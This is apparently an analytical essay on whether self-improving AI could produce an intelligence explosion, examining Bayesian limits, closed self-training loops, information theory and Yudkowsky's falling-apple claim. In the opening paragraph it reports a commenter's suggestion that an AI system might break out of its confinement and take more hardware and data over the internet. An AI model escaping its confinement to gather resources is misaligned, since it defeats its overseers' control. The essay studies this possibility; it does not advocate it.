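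An agent also doesn't have to stay within its original hardware and data. A Reddit user whose comment appears in the thread suggested that a system might improve just enough to break out of its confinement and get more of both over the internet. Benthall's analysis doesn't rule this out, because it leaves the recalcitrance of data unknown. The commenter who asked for a proportional rise agreed that strict limits on data would probably slow an explosion, but thought that a system with internet access would have far more data than it could process. But a commenter who shared Benthall's emphasis on data suggested that people are so much more capable than chimpanzees, despite small differences in brain structure, because people can learn from what their contemporaries and ancestors have worked out.

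### Reasoning with limited memory

Benthall models an agent that could carry out the whole calculation, given enough speed and accuracy. A commenter in Benthall's thread objected that real reasoning is more than applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. If it weren't, people would differ in intelligence only because of their processing speed and the data they had seen. The commenter held that the hard part is finding good approximations to the likelihood P(D|H) when data and memory are scarce.

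Suppose an agent diagnoses diseases from 40 symptoms, each present or absent. A full table of likelihoods for a single disease would need 2^40 entries, about 1.1 trillion. A practical agent instead uses a simpler model of which symptoms tend to occur together, and its diagnoses depend heavily on how well it chooses that model.

Benthall could fairly answer that a better simplification is just a more accurate calculation, which his table already includes. But "accuracy" then covers most of what people would call insight, not just the avoidance of rounding errors, and the distance to a perfect update may be enormous because exact inference takes so much computation. *Against strong bayesianism* objects more broadly, accepting Bayesian methods in statistics but denying that the Bayesian ideal is a useful guide to less capable agents, whether human or artificial. If that is right, we can infer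 little from the limits of an ideal agent about how quickly a much weaker one would improve.

Benthall grants that statisticians may dispute whether Bayes' rule is the best formulation of prediction, but he sets the question aside to convey the intuition behind his argument.

### Can an agent improve its own prior?

The strongest of Benthall's four claims is that the agent can't improve its prior intelligently at all, though it can improve its accuracy and speed up to a point. A commenter replied that agents do learn good priors from experience, and that doing so is a critical part of becoming capable.

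A small change to the coin example shows how. The coins now come from a large crate in which either 10% or 90% are two-headed, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 50%. It therefore also gives a 50% probability that a coin it draws is two-headed. If that coin landed heads three times in a row, the probability would rise to 89%.

Suppose that the agent first draws three other coins, looks at both sides of each, and finds that all three are fair. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 if 10% of the coins are two-headed, and 0.1³ = 0.001 if 90% are. The agent becomes 99.9% sure that it has the crate with few two-headed coins. It then draws a fourth coin, to which it assigns a 10.1% probability of being two-headed. Flipping three heads with this coin raises that probability only to 47%.

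Statisticians call this a hierarchical prior, a prior over priors. The agent has improved its prior for the fourth coin by reasoning from evidence, not by luck. An agent with a large store of past observations could do the same for each new problem. It could also write a successor that starts with the improved priors, so the successor wouldn't have to relearn them.

Part of Benthall's claim still holds. The improvement came from looking at three coins, so he could reasonably count it as a gain from data. The successor would start with only what its predecessor had learned. The agent also started with the 50–50 belief about the crates, and although it could treat that belief as uncertain too, some belief at the top level has to be fixed in advance. As with the bent coin, this agent could never discover that half the coins in the crate were two-headed.

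An agent also shouldn't change its prior without evidence, because it would expect the new prior to be less accurate. Suppose it believes that a coin has a 10% chance of being two-headed and considers announcing 30% instead. By its own estimate, its expected squared error would rise from 0.09 to 0.13. It would expect any other change to increase its error too, unless it had found a mistake in its earlier reasoning.

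Benthall is right about the beliefs an agent has before it sees any data, but not if he means the prior it brings to each new problem. That prior matters a great deal in practice, because a self-improving program would almost always have some experience relevant to the problem.

Statisticians also revise their models in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. Gelman (2012), in *Incoherence of Bayesian data analysis*, says that his cycle of building, fitting and checking a model needs outside human intervention, and asks how a computer could do it. He often prefers to expand a model rather than average over a fixed set, and reports that trouble typically comes from the prior over the larger model. This supports Benthall insofar as strict updating can't add a hypothesis missing from the agent's list. But Gelman's practice also shows that a person can improve a prior intelligently by noticing where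 a model goes wrong. An AI with a statistician's skills could do the same, though it would no longer be the simple Bayesian agent of Benthall's model.

### Sotala's opposite conclusion

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), starts from nearly the same premise as Benthall, that intelligence is the ability to predict, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Specifically, he asks how much better than people an AI could become at learning from little data which actions best serve its goals.

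Sotala takes the limits of prediction seriously. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow over the forecast period. If the errors doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead equally accurately would require measurements 32 times as precise. More computing power alone doesn't solve this problem. Some critics infer that beyond a certain point, more intelligence brings little benefit.

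Sotala replies that the existence of limits doesn't mean people are close to them, or that going from below human ability to above it has to take long. The LessWrong commenters found the same gap in Benthall's argument, and Sotala tries to fill it with evidence from human experts.

He argues that experts rely on mental representations to pick out which features of a situation matter. He retells the story of a firefighter lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and the lieutenant ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The real fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant had seen very little, but it was enough because he knew what to expect.

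People acquire such knowledge through practice with feedback, and this part of Sotala's evidence favours Benthall. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts do poorly, often because they don't find out quickly or clearly whether they were right. A program could play chess against itself and get reliable feedback from the rules, but it can't use this method to check whether its forecasts of a foreign election are accurate.

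The best evidence on Sotala's side comes from a forecasting tournament. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Sotala describes the "superforecasters" of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, who answered questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a given date. They had no special expertise on most of the questions, yet they outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Their error score after the first year was 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

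This suggests that people can learn to predict considerably better with an ordinary human brain and no privileged data. However, the superforecasters may have spent longer gathering news than the other participants, in which case part of their lead came from data. The result is weaker evidence about how fast a machine could improve, or how far it could surpass the best people. Sotala's conclusions became more cautious on this point. The abstract of the preprint called it plausible that AI could take over major roles within days or weeks, while the abstract of the revised manuscript says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

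## What can be gained by computing better on the same data

Benthall grants that an agent can improve its calculations until it reaches a perfect Bayesian update at the top speed of its hardware. How much the agent can gain this way depends on how far real reasoners are from that limit. An agent that can only rewrite its own code will soon run out of improvements if they are close to it, but could improve enormously before needing new data if they are very far from it.

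### How far real inference falls short

The coin example has only two hypotheses, so anyone can do the update by hand. Realistic problems involve many uncertain facts that bear on one another. Statisticians often draw these as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each fact's probability depends on a few of the others. Gregory Cooper (1990) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. So a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large family of search problems quickly, from timetabling to logic puzzles. Nobody knows a fast method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

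The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", the network has one node for each of A, B and C, set to true or false by a fair coin flip, and a final node that is true whenever the whole formula is true. Four of the eight combinations satisfy the formula, so the final node has a 50% probability of being true. For any such formula, this probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can compute it can tell whether a solution exists. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

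Settling for a rough answer doesn't help in the worst case. An agent that answers "50%" to every question is never off by more than 50 percentage points. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard too. Suppose an agent had a fast method whose error was always below 50 points. It could assume that the 100-variable formula is true and ask for the probability that A is true. If the formula has a solution, an answer of 50% or more would mean the real probability isn't zero, so some solution has A true. An answer below 50% would mean the real probability isn't 100%, so some solution has A false. The agent could fix A accordingly, move on to B, and have a complete solution after 100 questions.

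Both theorems concern the hardest cases. Many networks have a simple structure that makes exact inference quick, and programs routinely solve logic puzzles with far more than 100 variables. So the theorems rule out a self-written program that is fast at everything, but we can't work out from them how much faster an agent could get at the problems it meets.

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but an agent can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each program that fits the data. The total only goes up. Because some programs are always still running, the agent can keep improving its approximation forever without knowing how close it is.

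*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) reports how well 26 language-model checkpoints predicted streams of digits generated by short programs. It compares them with a very simple Bayesian standard, a method that just counts how often each digit has come up so far. A Bayesian who gave this counting method a prior weight of only 10% could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it, because he would always give the actual digits at least a tenth of the probability that the counting method did.

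None of the 26 models stayed within that limit. After 24 digits, the best was 4.5 bits behind the counting method and the median was 36.5 bits behind, so the median model had given the actual digits about a hundred-billionth of the probability that the counting method gave them. The models were fairly small (0.8 to 35 billion parameters), were not built to predict digit streams, and gave some probability to continuations that the programs never produce. Still, a few lines of counting code would have done better on the same data, so the models did not fall short for lack of observations.

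### What an ideal Bayesian never has to work out

A person who doesn't know whether 8,633 is prime might start with a probability of about 22%, the share of odd numbers of that size that are prime. Trying one divisor after another eventually shows that 8,633 is 89 × 97, which lowers the probability to zero without any new observation of the outside world.

An ideal Bayesian couldn't have learned anything this way. The rules of probability require it to be certain of every logical truth, so if it accepts the rules of arithmetic, it already gives "8,633 is prime" a probability of zero. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent gains nothing by thinking, because it already believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

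Real agents are nowhere near this, and many questions that come up in self-improvement are like the one about 8,633. The agent already has the facts that determine whether a program contains a certain bug, or whether one sorting method always needs fewer steps than another, and only has to work out the answer. An analysis that starts with an ideal Bayesian leaves out what an agent gains by working out such answers.

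### What a closed loop cannot learn

Thinking doesn't help with every question. If someone flips a coin and hides it, neither the agent nor a cleverer successor can work out how it landed by reasoning. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise.

The theorem uses mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the coin example, the agent starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether its coin is two-headed. Three flips cut this to 0.21 bits on average, so the record of the flips carries 0.26 bits of information about the coin. If the agent writes down only whether most of the flips were heads, its note carries 0.09 bits. Nothing it writes based on the flips, however long, can carry more than 0.26 bits about the coin.

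In general, let X be some fact about the outside world, D the data an agent has about it, and Z anything the agent computes from D, with or without the help of random numbers unrelated to X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

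The term I(X; Z | D) is what Z adds for someone who already has D. It is zero, because Z was computed from D. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z), and since mutual information is never negative,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

In a closed loop, a model writes the training data for its successor, and no signal comes in from outside. The successor depends on the model only through those data, so the same theorem applies at each step. Whatever the training method, no generation can have more information about the outside world than the one before it.

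If a signal S does come in from outside, the limit for the next generation rises by I(X; S | Z), the information S carries about X that the current model doesn't already contain. Li and colleagues use this to explain why synthetic training data sometimes work very well and sometimes ruin a model. In their own work, they trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, though the answers it was judging stayed the same.

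In practice, closed loops tend to lose information. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a successor trained to imitate its predecessor can at best match it. With a finite sample, it will usually miss some rare outputs. In their simplest model, each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one. On average, the chance that two random outputs differ then shrinks by a fraction 1/N per generation, so with samples of 100 it halves in 69 generations.

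The same model suggests that outside data can remove most of the error even as their share of the mixture shrinks. Suppose they make up half of the mixture in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. By the hundredth round, their share is only about 1%, and about 1% of the model's original error remains. If the share shrinks much faster (a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth), half of the error remains forever.

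### Loops that improved anyway

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran self-training loops on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 15 rounds each. In every round, a "Questioner" made up mathematics problems, a "Solver" attempted them, and both then trained on the results. In the simplest version, accuracy on a set of test problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. By then the Solver was also finding fewer ways to reach a right answer, an average of 1.4 per problem, down from 2.6 at the peak. Across six loops, accuracy averaged 47.2% in each loop's best round and 39.0% at the end.

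One would expect this decline from a closed loop, but the simplest loop wasn't strictly closed. The experimenters graded its answers against the correct ones, and it got worse even with that outside help. The result therefore shows that repeated self-training can do damage, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of information caused the damage.

Wang and colleagues also built an improved loop, which concentrates on unfamiliar material and stops when another round adds little new. It used no answer key. The Solver attempted each problem several times and treated its most common answer as correct. Even so, the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. The researchers' choice of settings added a little outside information, but hardly enough to account for a gain of 11 percentage points.

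Majority voting shows how a model can use more computation to improve without new information from outside. Suppose a model gets one kind of yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. If it makes nine independent attempts, the majority will be right 73% of the time. A successor trained on the majority answers can learn to give the better answer in one attempt. But on questions the model gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 27%. Repeated rounds could therefore strengthen its mistakes along with its knowledge, which may partly explain why such loops eventually decline.

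When Wang and colleagues then fed problems from outside collections, without their solutions, into the improved loop, the average rose by another 2.1 points. So reworking what the model already had produced a substantial but limited gain, and new material helped it continue. This is roughly what Benthall would predict, though he gives no reason to expect the first gain to be so large.

### Does a limit on information limit ability?

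Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, derived a related limit for programs that rewrite themselves. In a mailing-list message of September 2008, he restricted recursive self-improvement to systems that use no outside information after the start. In his model, each program writes a successor that is better at some fixed goal. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* reports Mahoney's result that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

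Anyone who has the first program and the number n can recreate the nth program by running the sequence. The shortest description of the nth program is therefore at most the length of the first program, plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write n, plus a small overhead. By this measure, the millionth program contains about 20 bits more than the first, and the billionth about 30. Peter de Blanc, writing on the same mailing list, had described a machine that keeps producing copies of itself with the model number increased by one. Its complexity grows slowly in the same way, though the machine never gets better.

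Yampolskiy is right that self-improvement could yield only a very limited gain in knowledge, if "knowledge" means facts about the outside world. The data processing inequality leads to the same conclusion. But this limit doesn't imply that the programs could gain only a little ability.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is the clearest counterexample. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* compares AlphaZero after one game of practice with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, since the code that produces them differs only in the number of games, but only the second can play Go well without more practice. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which is much of what a self-improving agent would want to reduce.

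A better program can even be simpler than a worse one. Another commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other uses the formula for a parabola, which takes less space and predicts better. Conversely, an agent could add a million bits of complexity by storing a million random coin flips, without becoming any more capable.

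Yudkowsky takes this further in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and eventually builds an enormous civilization. By definition, nothing that civilization discovers adds to the 400 bits. Yet the civilization would be far better at mathematics than the person who wrote the program, whose brain takes many more bits to describe. Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system can never increase its Kolmogorov complexity without a source of true randomness, but denies that this prevents it from improving itself. The thought experiment needs an absurd amount of computing power, so it shows only that containing little information wouldn't stop a program from improving itself, while a lack of time or memory still could.

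Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. This argument holds for what a program could do with unlimited time, but it doesn't rule out improvement when time is limited.

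A limit on complexity does limit ability in one sense. For any program that predicts the next bit in a sequence, a slightly longer program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, making every prediction wrong. So no program can learn to predict all the sequences that programs a little longer than itself can generate, and a closed agent can't escape this limit by rewriting itself.

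But real programs probably fall far short of that limit. *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a similar limit on deciding which programs eventually halt. In theory, a machine with 500 internal states might decide this for all machines with up to about 500 states. Yudkowsky writes that he would be astonished to find one that could decide it for all machines with up to even 50.

### How computation makes information usable

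*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what the classical theory leaves out. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information both imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its practice games, because everything it learned follows from the rules of the game and a short training program. The paper regards this as a fault in the measures, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

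Their alternative considers only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit. Each program's score is its own length plus the average length of the data when encoded using its predictions. The length of the program with the lowest score is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited time can find in them. The average length of the data encoded using that program's predictions is their time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

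The two parts depend on how much computing time the observer has. Suppose a cryptographic generator turns a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits of output. The output contains only 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure, because the key determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic computing power, a secure generator's output is almost entirely noise and has next to no structure to learn. An observer with unlimited computing power could search for the key and predict the whole output.

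In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and stable shapes called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power doesn't need to know about gliders, because it can apply the rules step by step. An observer with less computing power can predict better if it learns the shapes and how they move, so in this sense it can learn more structure than the rules contain.

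This is a good answer to the objection that the data processing inequality rules out self-improvement, but it doesn't show how large the gains would be. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. They acknowledge that this is very modest compared with what they see in some natural data. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, and that this structure may not be useful for a given task.

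Zenil and colleagues, who are much more sceptical about self-improving language models, concede the same point. They write, "Formal information conservation sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method." Their example is a list of n positions, all zeros except for a single 1. The list determines where the 1 is, but a learner that can inspect only some of the positions may not find it. With 1,024 positions, the complete list carries 10 bits about the location. A learner that inspects half of it gets 5.5 bits on average. More computation lets it inspect more positions, but it can never get more than 10 bits.

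They reject the idea that a model can improve just by imitating its own output. In their view, it also needs some way to test its proposals, such as an experiment, a game's rules or a proof checker. An agent has to get experimental results from outside, but a proof checker is only a program, so a seed could contain one from the start.

In 2026 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, showed how much can remain undiscovered in rules that everyone already knows. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.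 In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. An ideal Bayesian would have known the answer in 1939. Mathematicians needed 87 years because they lacked an idea, not data. Fable had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, so this isn't an example of a small seed improving itself. But it shows that better thinking about known rules can turn up something important even after decades of expert work.

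The quick check also matters for self-improvement, because an agent that can recognize a good answer when it finds one can search without outside help. It could search this way for a proof, or for a rewrite of its code that must give the same results in fewer steps, but it could not check on its own whether its successor will understand people better.

### Where the ceiling is

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. He scores every agent between 0 and 1 on how well it would be expected to achieve its goals across all possible environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI, his uncomputable ideal agent, has the highest possible score. No real agent can reach that score, but some could get closer and closer to it.

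How much such a limit matters depends on how hard the task is. In tic-tac-toe, a program can learn to play perfectly, after which a faster computer only makes the same moves sooner. In chess, where perfect play is out of reach in practice, programs can keep improving for a very long time. Hutter doubts that humans are anywhere near the top of his scale and sees no good argument that they are, though he says he can't rule it out.

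The scale is also debatable. An agent whose score rises from 0.99 to 0.999 has improved by less than 1%. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − score) instead, it has improved tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but adds that a tiny advantage might decide who wins among very capable agents.

Hutter does think that an intelligence explosion is implausible in an isolated virtual society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improve. This is close to Benthall's conclusion, but Hutter gives little argument for it.

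An agent may also get stuck well below the ceiling. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. As an illustration, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds, for a total gain of about 24%. The program stops there because it has used up its one method of improvement, even if a completely different design would be a thousand times faster. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can replace their whole approach more than once.

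Mathematicians now know the limit on how far one important calculation can be sped up. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October 2026, which outside researchers have since re-proved. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the value of 9/4 formalized in the proof checker Lean. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

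If only the exponent mattered, this would be a large gain with no further gains after it, because no agent, however intelligent, could lower the exponent below 9/4. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes about 10^12 steps and a method with an exponent of 9/4 takes about 10^9, a thousand times fewer. A method with an exponent of 2.37 takes only about three times as many steps as the 9/4 method.

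But an exponent describes only how the number of steps grows as the matrices get larger. It leaves out constant factors, which Yampolskiy notes can decide which method is faster in practice. Suppose the new method needed a million times n^2.25 steps. It would beat the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, each with over 10^16 entries, so it would be useless for the matrices in today's neural networks. The proof also doesn't rule out an agent reducing the constant factors, making better use of its chips, or finding a way to learn that needs fewer multiplications.

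## How much can be learned from few observations

The better an agent computes, the closer it gets to the conclusions its data support. If a little data supports many conclusions, an agent that can only rewrite its own code could improve a great deal before it needed more data. Benthall left open whether a little data does support that many, listing the recalcitrance of data as unknown.

### Three frames of a falling apple

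Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He makes his argument through a story in which people stand for an AI and the beings who send them a message stand for its makers. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. People read the changes as ones and zeros, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The grid takes seven weeks to arrive. After years of work, one of the two leading theories is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid comes ten years later and fits small movements of these objects, so physicists propose equations of motion.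 The third contains the first information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from about two megabytes of data. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and people eventually outwit them.

Yudkowsky concludes that people waste most of what their observations could teach them, and that even Einstein was more than "a million light-years" from using his efficiently. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, since on average each additional bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with a fact provides no information about it. But he thinks people who mention this limit tend to assume it is close to human performance, which the theory doesn't imply.

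In the story, a whole civilization spends ten years thinking about each frame, which illustrates how computation can substitute for data. But the story isn't evidence that the method would work, because its author decided that the alien physics would be simple enough to decode. The people also start with calculus, geometry and computer science, which a small seed would have to work out for itself.

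In 2022 a LessWrong user tried a version of this on real people, posting an unexplained binary file and giving readers two weeks to work out what had produced it. According to *alien message contest solution*, they needed two days. The file was a long list of numbers generated by a simple rule, which took two numbers x and y from the front of a queue and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back. The organizer took this as evidence for the power of intelligence, but admitted that the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file contained everything the system had done, whereas a video of an apple contains only a few measurements from a vastly larger system. The organizer also noted that output from a cryptographic generator would have been nearly impossible to decode.

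### What the frames contain

The physicist who blogs as titotal examined Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal argues that an agent would learn a great deal from the first few images. It could notice that a patch of red dots moves together and that the middle shifts more than the edges, and infer that the patch is probably a solid object turning in three dimensions. With a third frame, it could consider acceleration. After that the returns would fall quickly, and frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

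Three frames of a falling apple are too few to test even a simple law such as constant acceleration. The agent can fit any three heights exactly by adjusting the starting height, the starting speed and the acceleration. If it uses only the apple's height, it needs at least four frames to prove the law wrong.

More frames wouldn't reveal what causes the acceleration. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds this force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, or roughly a millionth of the width that one webcam pixel covers. titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller.

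To explain the apple's fall by gravity, the agent has to assume that an object some 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture lies out of view. titotal lists rival explanations that need no such object. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. Even if the agent guessed that masses attract, it couldn't tell whether the force weakens with the square of the distance or in some other way, since the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes.

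Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between balls in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The early evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's was just as hard to obtain. It included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

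titotal also played a trick on readers by asking them to consider how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass. Both pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

### Having a hypothesis and having evidence for it

Much of this dispute is about what it means to "consider" a theory. For two competing theories, Bayes' rule says that

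odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one theory than under the other. Suppose that an agent thinks Newton's theory 100 times as probable as Einstein's. The two theories predict the same frames to well within a webcam's accuracy, so the ratio is 1. The odds are still 100 to 1 after three frames, and would be after three million. The video could raise the probability of both theories at the expense of others, but it couldn't help the agent choose between them.

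The choice therefore depends on the prior. One commenter on titotal's post argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or even simpler, to a mind fluent in its geometry. Einstein's field equations fit on one line. titotal replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is much easier to program, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant acceleration. The commenter answered that this confuses how simple a law is with how quickly a computer can run it, and that Solomonoff's prior penalizes only length. titotal granted that Einstein's theory could be the simplest for someone who knew everything Einstein did about light and motion, but not for an agent that had seen three pictures. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

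An ideal Solomonoff predictor would have general relativity among its hypotheses before it observed anything, because it considers every computable hypothesis. A real agent has to find the theory first. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that even finding it takes evidence. Picking out the right answer from a hundred million alternatives takes about 27 bits, since 2^27 is about 134 million. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must have had most of the evidence he needed when he first thought of the equations.

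This is a good point about a person who settles on one theory and turns out to be right. It doesn't apply to an agent that considers millions of theories, since a mathematician exploring curved geometry could write down Einstein's equations without having observed anything. Yudkowsky's claim may well be true if it means only that a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity. But then the theory would come almost entirely from the agent's skill at mathematics, and very little from observing the apple. If the claim means that the agent would have good reason to rely on general relativity, titotal's objections seem decisive. A later summary, *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, makes the more modest and plausible claim that one or two frames could be enough to deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies.

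### Telling hypotheses apart and measuring a quantity

How quickly an agent learns from data depends on what it is trying to find out. Suppose it knows that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and it thinks the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is biased, ten flips will typically give six heads and four tails, which multiplies the odds by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 340 flips on average. If the coin is fair, the agent needs about the same number to reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

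Another 340 flips bring the odds to about a million to one. So a steady supply of data makes the agent exponentially more certain.

Now suppose the coin could have any bias, and the agent estimates its chance of heads, p, from n flips. The typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many flips.

| Flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time | Typical odds for "60%" against "fair" | Typical error in measuring an unknown bias |
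|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 to 1 | 4.9 percentage points |
| 400 | 3,100 to 1 | 2.4 |
| 1,600 | 100 trillion to 1 | 1.2 |
| 6,400 | 10^56 to 1 | 0.6 |

To halve its error every month, an agent would need to quadruple its total data every month. After a year, it would need about 17 million times as much as it started with. If it started with 100 coin flips and got only 100 more each month, its error would fall by a factor of 3.6 over the year, compared with 4,096 if the error halved every month.

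The exponential growth in the middle column is also less useful than it looks. At odds of 1,000 to 1, the agent puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 59.99%. At a million to one, the figure is 59.99999%, so its bets would hardly change. As with the bent coin earlier, an agent whose list leaves out the truth can go wrong. If the real bias were 58%, it would become more and more certain that it was 60%.

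A self-improving agent faces both problems. Suppose its current version solves 50% of a set of test problems, and it must determine whether a new version solves 50% or 60%. It needs about 340 problems to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the correct answer. If the possible gain is only one percentage point, it needs about 34,500, a hundred times as many. For chess or formal proofs, the extra problems require only computing time, but for predicting people, each result has to come from the outside world.

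### What Solomonoff's bound promises

Solomonoff induction seems to escape the square root. As Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, states the theorem in his doctoral thesis (Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*), for any computable process μ that generates a stream of bits,

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

Here Sₜ is the expected squared difference at step t between the Solomonoff predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process, in bits.

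The proof relies on the true process being one of the predictor's hypotheses, with a weight of 2^−K(μ). As with the counting method earlier, this weight guarantees that the predictor never falls more than K(μ) bits behind one that uses the true process from the start. By a standard inequality, the total expected squared error is at most half the expected shortfall, measured in natural logarithms. A shortfall of K(μ) bits is K(μ) ln 2 in those units, which gives the formula.

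A commenter on titotal's post reports that Yudkowsky puts the complexity of the laws of physics at only about 500 bits. For a process of that complexity, the limit on the predictor's expected total squared error is about 173. The probability it assigns to the next bit would then be off by ten percentage points or more for, on average, at most about 17,300 bits, however long the stream. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 7.4 million bits.

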